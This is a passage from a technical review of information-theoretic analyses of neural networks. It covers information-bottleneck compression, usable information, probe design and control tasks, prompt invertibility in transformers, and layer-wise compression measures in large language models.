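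Later accounts sometimes make this sound more favourable to the original theory than it was. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) credits Goldfeld and colleagues with finding a compression phase in ReLU networks, but the appendix to Goldfeld and colleagues' paper reports almost no compression in the ReLU version of the 2017 network.

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by training networks whose activations could take at most 256 values in each layer. The networks computed with only those values, so any information lost was lost by the network itself, and the researchers could measure the loss exactly. In the 2017 task, the output layer compressed with both activation functions. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. The other tanh layers kept nearly all their information throughout training.

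They then trained ReLU networks on MNIST. A network that narrowed to two neurons showed small compression phases but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and nearly all their layers held the maximum amount of information throughout training. When Lorenzen and colleagues allowed only 16 values per activation in the 2017 task, the layers lost more information, much as in the original plots, but the networks also fitted the data less well. This suggests that the 30 bins had obscured distinctions the networks needed.

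In their abstract, Saxe and colleagues describe the original results as more than artifacts of binning. That description is fair for the output layer and the last tanh layer, but it gives little support to the broader view that every layer moves towards the compressed end of the information curve.

Geiger compared 20 sets of experiments on the information plane. Lorenzen and colleagues count six that found compression, five that did not, and nine with mixed results. One of the five was Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi's study of infinitely wide networks. Geiger argues that many of these results don't conflict, because different estimators measure different things under the same name. Most of the reported compression is compatible with activations shrinking or clustering. Geiger also finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for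 one, since networks that keep almost all the information about their inputs can still reach state-of-the-art accuracy.

The strongest later result in the theory's favour is an upper bound on the gap between training error and error on new inputs, which Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*. The bound shrinks as the number of training examples increases. It grows with I(X;T|Y), the information a layer holds about the input beyond what the label reveals, and with how much the trained encoder depends on its particular training set. Less irrelevant information therefore gives a better guarantee. But a network that keeps irrelevant information may still do well, because this is only an upper bound, and Kawaguchi and colleagues say that compression is only one way to control the error. The bound also doesn't show that ordinary training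 makes I(X;T|Y) small. If the input can be recovered exactly from a layer, I(X;T|Y) equals H(X|Y), which training can't change.

### Inferring that S has gone

When a plot of I(X;T) falls during training, or from one layer to the next, a property S unrelated to the target may still be present in the network. In the one-neuron model, let S be whether X is further than 1 from zero. With w = 3, an input of 1.0 gives 0.9951 and an input of 2.0 gives 0.99999. Both outputs fall in the top bin, as does the output for any input above about 0.56, so the bin doesn't determine S for any of these inputs. But the next layer receives the exact output and could compute S from it.

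Neither longer training nor greater depth therefore guarantees that information about S has gone. In a feed-forward network, that information can't increase from one layer to the next, but it can stay the same. Changes in the total, I(X;T), also don't show whether S remains, because a one-bit property could vanish while I(X;T) rises or survive while it falls by several bits.

The clustering results give a more modest reason to expect S to become harder to read. If a layer pulls inputs with the same label together, differences within a label become small compared with differences between labels. A property that varies within a label, such as the orientation of the pattern in the 2017 task, would then account for less of the layer's variation. A little noise or rounding could hide it, and a probe might need more data to find it. This is a prediction about usable information, and it depends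 on how tightly the layer clusters its inputs.

The theorems about optimal encoders still hold. They set a limit for any encoder, and a researcher can measure how far a real layer is from that limit as long as the network has finitely many inputs or real noise. In the 2017 task, a layer that distinguishes all 4,096 patterns keeps at least 6 bits that an optimal encoder would discard, so its score is at least 6 bits worse than the best possible, whatever β is. Because the gap is that large, the bound from the bottleneck can't rule out that the layer retains any given yes-or-no property of the input.

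## Why can a later layer be easier to read than an earlier one?

In a feed-forward network, information about a property S can't increase with depth, but probe scores often do. ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers, starts with a vector for each word that doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech. Accuracy was 93.7% from those initial vectors and 97.5% from the next layer.

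*The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, proves a strong version of the inequality. The earliest of any set of layers holds as much information about the action as the whole set, because the network computes all the others from it. If information were all that mattered, probing a later layer instead of an earlier one would never help.

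A later layer can be easier to read than an earlier one for two reasons. Probes measure how much information a simple reader can extract, and computation between the layers can increase that amount. Most probes also read only one token position, and attention can bring information to that position from others.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by choosing a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes a layer's state t and gives a probability f[t](s) to each value s of the property. The uncertainty left for this family is the lowest average loss that any member can reach:

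H_V(S|T) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[T](S)].

H_V(S) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see the layer. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(T→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|T).

V-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V be able to ignore their input. It equals Shannon's I(S;T) when V contains every possible predictor. Unlike Shannon information, it is asymmetric, since S can be easy to predict from T even when T is hard to predict from S.

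Processing can make information easier to read. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information about its topic, but it allows a program that classifies ordinary text to identify the topic.

For a smaller example, let the input be two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and let S be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise (S = X₁ XOR X₂). The input determines S, so it contains 1 bit of information about S. Logistic regression on the raw bits computes a score z = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + b and predicts S = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^{−z}).

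| X₁ | X₂ | S | Score from the raw bits | h = X₁ AND X₂ | X₁ + X₂ − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b | 1 | 0 |

The two scores for S = 1 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two scores for S = 0. The average score is therefore the same for both values of S, whatever the weights are. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, spreading the scores around their average can only increase the loss. The probe does best by giving every input a probability of ½, which results in a loss of 1 bit. Guessing without the input gives the same loss, so the usable information is 0.

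If a layer contains X₁, X₂ and a hidden unit h = max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1), which computes X₁ AND X₂, then S = X₁ + X₂ − 2h, a linear function of the layer. A probe with the score 10(X₁ + X₂ − 2h − ½) has a loss of about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Adding h therefore raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, although the Shannon information was already 1 bit. If the next layer dropped h and kept X₁ and X₂, the usable information would fall back to 0.

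A more powerful reader could extract S from the raw bits by multiplying pairs of them. But if the two relevant bits were among 4,000, it would have to learn a weight for each of about 8 million products. A linear probe on a layer that includes h would need only about 4,000 weights. With limited labelled data, this difference can determine whether a monitor works. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from N examples. The bound typically shrinks like 1/√N, but it is looser for more complex families of readers.

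Only some kinds of processing can raise usable information. If a layer applies a function g to T, and following g with any reader in V gives another reader in V, then usable information can't increase, because that combined reader could have read T directly. A linear function of a linear function is linear, so a purely linear layer never helps an unrestricted linear probe. Any gain for such a probe has to come from nonlinear steps, such as activation functions.

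The network's weights also matter. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) lists prior knowledge stored in the weights as one reason why usable information can differ from Shannon information. For example, given a fixed set of reference facts, the words "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are enough to determine that the sentence is false, so the input already contains that information. But a linear probe on the raw words has no access to those facts. By a later layer, the network may have compared the sentence with what it learned in training, and the probe can then read the result.

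The choice of reader can also make a depth curve misleading. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks usable information about the right answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer. That step is trained on the last layer's format. The curve could therefore rise because later layers are closer to that format, even if a probe trained separately on each layer would do equally well at every depth.

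### Moving information between positions

In a transformer, the data processing inequality applies to all positions taken together, so a single position can still gain information about S when attention copies it from earlier words. But in a left-to-right model, a position can never hold more information about S than the text up to that point does, so a probe at that position can't detect a harmful phrase that comes later, at any layer.

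Voita and Titov's experiments suggest how much of a probe's improvement can come from mixing in context, before any learning. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. The probe could read only the vectors of the words in question:

| Accuracy on | Word vectors alone | First layer, random weights | First layer, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
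| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |

Random mixing accounts for most of the gain on grammatical relations but little of the gain on phrases. Voita and Titov say the random layer does better than the word vectors because the vectors lack context and so don't hold enough information about the task. Training adds a further gain.

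### Different prompts, different vectors

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a transformer almost surely gives different prompts different last-token vectors, and their proof relies on the same ability to move information. Because the model is real-analytic in its weights (a strong form of smoothness), two prompts get the same vector either at every setting of the weights or only on a set of settings with zero volume. The proof therefore only requires one setting that gives them different vectors. If the prompts differ in an earlier token, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy the information there.

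Training doesn't undo this. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside a set of zero volume, it can't flatten a region into one of lower dimension. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth components, initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, and step sizes between 0 and 1.

Real models use rounded numbers, so the experiments matter. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts, counting any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two last-token vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle one and 0.620 in the last. The team also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and found no collision among 343 billion pairs.

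Their reconstruction algorithm works through the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from a layer of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The algorithm also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with weights rounded to 4 bits. In theory, it tolerates any noise smaller than half the gap between the closest candidates.

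The algorithm needs the vectors from every position in the layer. The last vector alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave decoding it efficiently to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes between different senses of "invertible". A transformer's components can map different vectors to the same output, so the model isn't invertible for arbitrary vectors, but it is for actual prompts. The paper's own definition requires that someone can find the inverse in practice, which is closer to usable information than to Shannon information.

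These results limit how much attention can explain. The first layer to contain attention can already give the last position a vector that identifies the whole prompt. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) studies last-token vectors layer by layer and finds that, in an idealised model, the vectors for different prompts generically stay distinct at all layers throughout training. So if a last-token probe improves between layers 5 and 15, the position has not gained Shannon information in the exact sense. Models whose attention reaches back only a limited distance are an exception, because information from distant tokens needs several layers to arrive. The information can still become easier to distinguish from noise. The growing distances in Llama are consistent with this but are weak evidence, because residual-stream vectors also generally get longer with depth.

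Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. By the same argument, a probe's success doesn't show that a layer gained the information, because earlier layers had it too. As with the tanh networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, the exact amount of information is the same at every layer, and only how easy it is to read changes.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe?

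If every layer determines S, a strong enough probe with enough data could predict S from any of them. A high score may then reflect what the probe computes more than how the layer represents S. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same probe to predict the tags. The tags were unrelated to the structure of the language, so the probe had to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

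On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of parts of speech and 71.2% of random tags. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was far better at memorising, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably help.

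Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. The ideal solution to the random task is a lookup table, and looking up a word's usual part of speech is also a reasonable way to do the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem. A probe that works by prompting the language model itself got 74.48% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A control task can measure the probe's own capacity only if the model being probed contributes nothing to learning the random labels.

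Voita and Titov's alternative is to measure how hard it is to learn S from a layer. Suppose Alice has the layer's vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next, larger batch. They continue until Bob has all n labels. With K possible labels and batches that end at t₁, t₂, and so on, the total length in bits is

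L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their vectors),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, the later batches are cheap and the total is short. In a second version, Alice sends the probe's weights as well, so a complicated probe costs more. The two versions gave similar results.

On ELMo's word vectors, the ordinary probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The code length was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits), which is the more sensible result. It was also more stable across random seeds. The first layer had the higher accuracy on parts of speech with one seed and the second layer did with another, but the code length was always shorter for the first.

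So the choice of measure can decide which layer comes out best:

| Part of speech | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity, same probe | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Code length, probe with two hidden layers (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits |

The second layer's higher selectivity comes from a drop in the control score, from 71.2% to 65.2%. Individual words are harder to recognise there, so a probe is less likely to rely on them, but this isn't evidence that parts of speech are easier to read. Code length is the more relevant measure when choosing a layer for a monitor with few labelled examples.

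Pimentel and colleagues favour the strongest probe available, but they point out that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation. A perfect probe for harmfulness would likewise score the same at every layer. Comparing layers therefore requires restricting the probe, and the restriction should match the intended reader. Pimentel and colleagues cite the paper by Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt to define how easily information can be extracted.

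*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to language models. It trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will lead to success on the task. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state comes. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could similarly test whether a harmfulness probe detects only the topic by shuffling labels among requests on the same topic.

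### Can the theorems be restated?

Since probes measure usable information, the most relevant version of the bottleneck would use it too. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, worked one out. Their representation T has to make Y readable for predictors in V while preventing those predictors from telling apart inputs with the same Y. To measure the second part, they consider every possible way N of assigning labels to inputs that share a class, and average the usable information about N. The objective is to minimise

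−I_V(T→Y) + β · average of I_V(T→N) within each class,

where β now weights compression instead of prediction.

If Y is a function of X and a representation fully meets both requirements, every predictor in V that uses it and fits the training data as well as possible also reaches the best achievable loss on new data. Dubois and colleagues also measured 562 ordinary networks and found that those closer to meeting the second requirement tended to generalise better.

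This gives a counterpart to the bound I(S;T) ≤ I(S;M). A yes-or-no property S of the input is one of the possible labelings N. At the optimum, there is no usable information about any N within a class, so no reader in V can predict S better than it could from the class alone.

The guarantee covers only that family of readers. Suppose the encoder draws a uniformly random bit R and stores both R and R XOR S. A linear probe can't extract anything about S from the pair, but a reader with one AND unit can recover S completely. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found on three datasets used in fairness research that features trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network usually leaked more of it to other types. A different monitor may therefore be able to recover S from a layer even when a linear probe can't.

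Successive refinement is harder to restate. Let F be an earlier layer and C a later one. The identity behind Equitz and Cover's proof still holds if the same family V reads the layers separately and together:

I_V(C→X) + I_V(F→X|C) = I_V(F→X) + I_V(C→X|F).

The last term is zero for Shannon information whenever the network computes C from F, but it can be positive for usable information. In the XOR example, the layer with the AND unit adds a full bit about S for a linear reader that already has the raw bits. The other half of the proof turns mutual information into the lengths of actual codes, and usable information has no such general link. A refinement theorem for usable information does not seem to exist yet.

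In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give a way to measure that last term for a target such as Y. They train a "stitcher" that maps the first representation to the second, then feed the result to the second representation's output head. Any increase in loss is the usable information that the second representation adds to the first. They state that results about Shannon information carry over if the families of predictors are "coherent".

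The data processing inequality would hold again for usable information if the reader of an early layer could run the layers in between before applying a linear probe. But this would also remove the effect we need to explain, that a later layer can be easier to read than an earlier one. A theory of ordinary probe results has to keep the same simple reader at every depth, and the information that reader can use may go up or down from one layer to the next.

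In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat observers with limited computing power more generally. They separate what looks random to such an observer from the structure it can learn, which they call epiplexity, and argue that deterministic computation can create both. One rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss. In their first code, Voita and Titov use essentially the same area to estimate how many bits are needed to describe the probe. But Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity for choosing training data, and it doesn't predict which properties a layer makes readable.

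For safety, measuring the quality of decisions directly may be more practical. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) compares the best decisions possible from a model's full state with the best possible from a given representation. It separates this gap from the loss that occurs when a restricted decision rule fails to extract useful information from the representation. According to the paper, a representation can allow accurate reconstruction of the input and still lack the information a system needs to choose between refusing, asking for clarification and giving limited help.

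## How much do the layers of large models compress?

In an ordinary language model, every layer's full state determines the prompt, so exact information about the input doesn't fall with depth. Nikolaou and colleagues found that reconstructing a prompt took only slightly longer from the last layer than from the first. Yet several recent papers report that large models compress their inputs, in one case almost optimally. Both can be true because these papers use "compression" for quantities other than the exact I(X;T). Only some of those quantities bear much on the bottleneck theory.

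### Measuring information with soft entropy

The 2017 experiment sorted each neuron's output into bins. That would take far too much memory in a large language model, which can have 64 layers with over 5,000 numbers per token in each. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use a cheaper estimator called soft entropy. For a given layer, it works like this:

1. Scale every token's vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
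2. Pick 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Compute the cosine between each token's vector and each reference point, and turn the 100 cosines into probabilities with a softmax. A temperature setting, adjusted to the width of the model's vectors, controls how strongly the nearest points dominate.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result. Divide by log 100, so that the maximum is 1.
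5. Repeat step 4 for each group of vectors that share a label x, such as the same current token.

The information about the label is then

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ_x p(x) H(T|X = x).

Suppose there are only two reference points and two equally common tokens. If one token's vectors give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other's give (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each token's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the vectors then turn towards each other until the probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the estimate falls to 0.03 bits. But the vectors still differ, and a probe could tell the tokens apart every time.

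The estimate therefore measures the information in a blurred copy of the vector, and by the data processing inequality, the vector itself contains at least as much. With 100 reference points, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The highest value for the current token in any finished model was 0.15 of this maximum, or about one bit.

### OLMo2 during pretraining

Conklin and colleagues applied this estimator to checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open language models, using 10,000 samples of web text. X is the text up to and including a given token, and Y is the text after it. Most long contexts occur only once, so the researchers cut both X and Y to between one and four tokens.

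With one token on each side, the 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about Y. Then, for most of pretraining, it lost information about X while keeping what it had about Y. This second phase began as the training loss started to level off. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the same pattern in small networks. With three or four tokens on each side, information about both X and Y fell in the later phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that longer stretches of preceding and following text are so alike that a model can't easily compress one without the other.

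The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same path, but the 1-billion-parameter model gained information about Y, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line that the paper treats as optimal. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Whether a model compresses seems to depend on its size relative to its training data, rather than on size alone. In the older Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2, and Conklin and colleagues consider the larger Pythia model undertrained.

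They also compared 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks:

| Measured in the model | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

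Preference information is the closest of these to a safety-relevant property S. Conklin and colleagues measured it by running preferred and rejected answers through each model, with "preferred" or "rejected" as the label. In the Llama family, models consistently held more of this information after post-training, the stage that trains a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. In the Gemma family, this was true only of the latest release.

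The correlation of 0.76 doesn't show that preserving preference information makes a model better. As Conklin and colleagues point out, raters often preferred answers because they were more relevant or more correct, so a more capable model would naturally be better at distinguishing preferred answers from the others. The 47 models also provide less evidence than 47 independent cases would, because models from the same family share data and methods.

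### From a whole model to a single layer

All these figures are averages over a model's layers. Suppose two layers each start with a value of 0.10, and training moves them to 0.02 and 0.14. The average falls to 0.08, although the second layer now holds more information. The OLMo2 results therefore don't show which layers compress, or whether late layers compress more than early ones, as the 2015 proposal requires. The estimator produces a value for each layer before averaging, so the same method could show both.

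Cutting the context short also breaks the bottleneck's assumption that Y – X – T is a Markov chain. A token's vector T depends on all the text before it, so if X is only the current token, T could hold information about the next token, Y, that X doesn't contain. In an extreme case, a vector that recorded only the previous word might help predict the next one while holding nothing about the current one. A falling estimate of I(X;T) could then mean that the model has replaced information about the current token with information about its context, which isn't compression in the bottleneck's sense.

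Conklin and colleagues call a model optimal when I(Y;T) = I(X;T), and they measure how close it comes by the ratio I(Y;T)/I(X;T). They note in a footnote that this line is generally a looser bound than the true information curve, which they could not compute for the largest vocabularies. If the input determines the target, the line and the curve coincide until the curve levels off, but the text so far rarely determines the next token. In the earlier example where Y matches a fair bit X 90% of the time, both layers were exactly on the curve, yet their ratios were only about 0.6, so a low ratio doesn't show that a model compresses badly.

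A ratio close to 1 would be strong evidence of optimal compression, since the true curve can't lie above the line. But this holds only if X includes everything the vector depends on. If X is cut to a few tokens, I(Y;T) could exceed I(X;T). Some models appear to cross the line when X is four tokens, and Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. The results are good evidence that pretraining has two phases by this measure, but much weaker evidence that the models end up near the information curve.

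### The valley in the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on individual layers. It used each layer's vectors as text embeddings, which are summaries that other programs use to classify, group or rank texts. On 32 such tasks, the best middle layer beat the last layer by an average of 2% to 16%, depending on the model.

They attribute this to middle layers discarding noise but keeping useful content, while the last layer becomes too specialised in predicting tokens. As evidence, they measure prompt entropy. They put the vectors of a prompt's tokens into a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues λ_i of ZZᵀ, and divide each by their sum to get shares p_i. Prompt entropy is then −Σ p_i log p_i. It is high when the token vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate.

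In Pythia, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. This dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models. BERT, which reads text in both directions, and most of the image transformers showed little compression. An image model that predicts one patch after another did have the dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to this kind of sequential training. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) applied two other measures of how widely vectors spread to eight language models. In all eight, the spread was low in the middle layers and rose towards the end. But only the Qwen models started high and then dropped, since the spread in the Llama and Mistral models was already close to the minimum in the first layers. Every model was near the minimum in the middle, so these measures couldn't show which one compressed most there.

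The start-of-text token alone may be enough to cause the valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that this token's vector becomes enormous in the middle layers, often a thousand or more times its usual length, and proves that a vector this large forces prompt entropy down.

Eleven tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1 have a prompt entropy of log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If the first vector becomes 100 times longer, its direction's share of the total squared length rises to 10,000/10,010, and the entropy falls to about 0.015 bits even though the other ten vectors haven't changed.

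To test this, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the start marker in Llama 3 8B. Prompt entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to its usual 0.02. Some other models produce the giant vector in several stages, and removing all of them eliminated the valley. This also fits Skean and colleagues' observation that the sharpest drop came after the outputs of attention and the MLP joined the residual stream. Once a giant vector enters the residual stream, it persists through later layers until something cancels it or the other vectors grow to a similar size.

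Soft entropy avoids this problem because it scales every vector to the same length. A valley in prompt entropy therefore doesn't imply a valley in soft entropy, and the OLMo2 results don't confirm those for Pythia.

### Are the most compressed layers the best embeddings?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think compression helps explain why middle layers make good embeddings. In their tests, linear probes and embedding tasks did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, while next-token prediction improved all the way to the end. But compression and embedding quality could easily have separate causes, even if both peak in the same broad region. If compression is the cause, removing the giant vector should make the embeddings worse.

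Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that the curves don't match. They tested whether each layer puts a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. For example, "a black cat beside a white dog" should be closer to "a white dog with a black cat next to it" than to "a white cat beside a black dog". They also trained probes to identify the current token, and ran embedding tasks at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for embeddings.

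Prompt entropy was lowest around 40% to 60% of the way through the layers, as Skean and colleagues would expect. But scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped there, and tokens were hardest to identify. The best embeddings came later, as entropy rose again, usually in the last few layers but not always the final one. A model that reads in both directions had a similar dip in performance with nearly constant prompt entropy, so low entropy isn't necessary for the dip.

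Studies still disagree about which layers give the best embeddings. Late peaks are unsurprising in the two embedding models, because their training directly rewards good output vectors, but this can't explain the late peaks in the ordinary Llama and Gemma models. *Where meaning lives* (2026) found the opposite for features of word meaning. In left-to-right models, fewer than 1% of the best layers by probe selectivity were in the last fifth of the network. The sharpness of the performance peak also varied a lot between models. So the best layer depends on the model and the task, and a researcher can't find it by looking for the minimum of prompt entropy.

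### Layers that lose information about the answer

Deleting some layers from a trained model can improve its accuracy, which looks like good evidence for a harmful bottleneck. Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) examined this result in *TAPIOCA*. Their method removes one layer at a time, always choosing the one whose removal helps most on a validation set, and stops when no further removal helps.

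Deleting layers helped only on inputs unlike those the model had been trained for. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics scored 87.5% on mathematics problems, and no deletion improved that score. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, deletions raised its score from 36.7% to 44.1%. In a small transformer trained to fit straight lines, deleting a layer reduced the average error from 0.041 to 0.034 on lines from a wider range than in training, but increased it from 0.000008 to 0.012 on familiar lines.

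Sharma and colleagues tested whether the deleted layers were bottlenecks by training a classifier at each layer to predict the answer and using it to estimate I(Y;T_ℓ). The estimate dropped markedly at several layers, and deleting the selected layers raised it at the next layer. They reject the bottleneck explanation, even though these results seem to support it, because the method also deleted layers that had increased the estimate. They argue instead that unfamiliar inputs produce vectors with unusual lengths and distances, and that some layers amplify the difference.

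A later layer can't recover Shannon information that an earlier layer lost, so estimates that fall and rise again must reflect how easily the classifier can read the answer. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. Under the logit lens, information about the answer emerges in the middle-to-late layers, and information available only from image and text together often dips near the end before jumping at the last layer. For two of the models, the logit lens gave no meaningful predictions before the last layer, so it couldn't measure them.

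A drop in such an estimate at a single layer means only that a monitor may do worse there. The deletion experiments also suggest that measuring a layer only on ordinary text can mislead, since the same layer may process unusual prompts very differently.

### Rebuilding a layer's input

A more direct way to see what a layer discards is to try to rebuild its input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to many small patches. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs an input patch from the layer's output for that patch. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces:

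R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the input patches).

In layers with filters larger than one pixel, recoverability generally fell with depth. In seven of the nine networks, it fell from about 1.0 in the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at its last such layer.

A layer's width relative to its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many directions contain 98% of the variance in a layer's input, and divided by the number of output channels. They call this effective compression. Four layers of ResNet50 have exactly the same shape, but their inputs differ:

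| Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

When effective compression was below 1, recoverability was close to 1 at any depth, because the layer had room for nearly everything in its input.

They also gave each layer random weights and repeated the measurement on the same inputs. On average, trained layers were slightly less recoverable than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks tested, which included four trained on smaller image collections. The average difference ranged from −0.10 to +0.04 across the networks. Most of the fall in recoverability therefore comes from a layer's shape and its inputs rather than its learned weights, although training does influence those inputs through the earlier layers. A low value alone is not evidence that a layer has learned to discard what the task doesn't need.

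Multiplying these values together also doesn't show how much of the original photograph reaches a late layer, because each value describes only one layer's own input. Neighbouring patches overlap, so detail that is hard to recover from one patch's output may be easy to recover from the whole layer. More powerful decoders recovered more from the narrow layers than linear ones did, so the linear figures are lower limits on what a decoder could recover.

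### Which measures test the bottleneck theory?

The bottleneck theory is about the trade-off between I(X;T) and I(Y;T), and the measures relate to it in different ways:

| Measure | What a low value means | Relation to the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-entropy information (Conklin and colleagues) | Directions reveal little about nearby tokens | Approximates I(X;T) and I(Y;T), averaged over layers |
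| Prompt entropy (Skean and colleagues) | A few directions dominate within a prompt | Measures neither |
| Classifier estimate (Sharma and colleagues) | A classifier predicts the answer poorly | Can give a lower bound on I(Y;T_ℓ) |
| Recoverability (Spiridonov and colleagues) | A linear decoder rebuilds the layer's input poorly | Related to I(T_{ℓ−1};T_ℓ) |

A layer's entropy can fall without any loss of information. Suppose its vectors vary equally in two directions, and one direction is then shrunk to a tenth of its size. Multiplying that direction by ten reverses the change, so no information is lost, and an unrestricted linear probe or decoder works as well as before. But the entropy of the layer's spread falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. Soft entropy can also change, because the vectors now point in different directions. Both entropies depend on the shape of the representation, as the estimates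 did when Saxe and colleagues assumed a fixed amount of noise.

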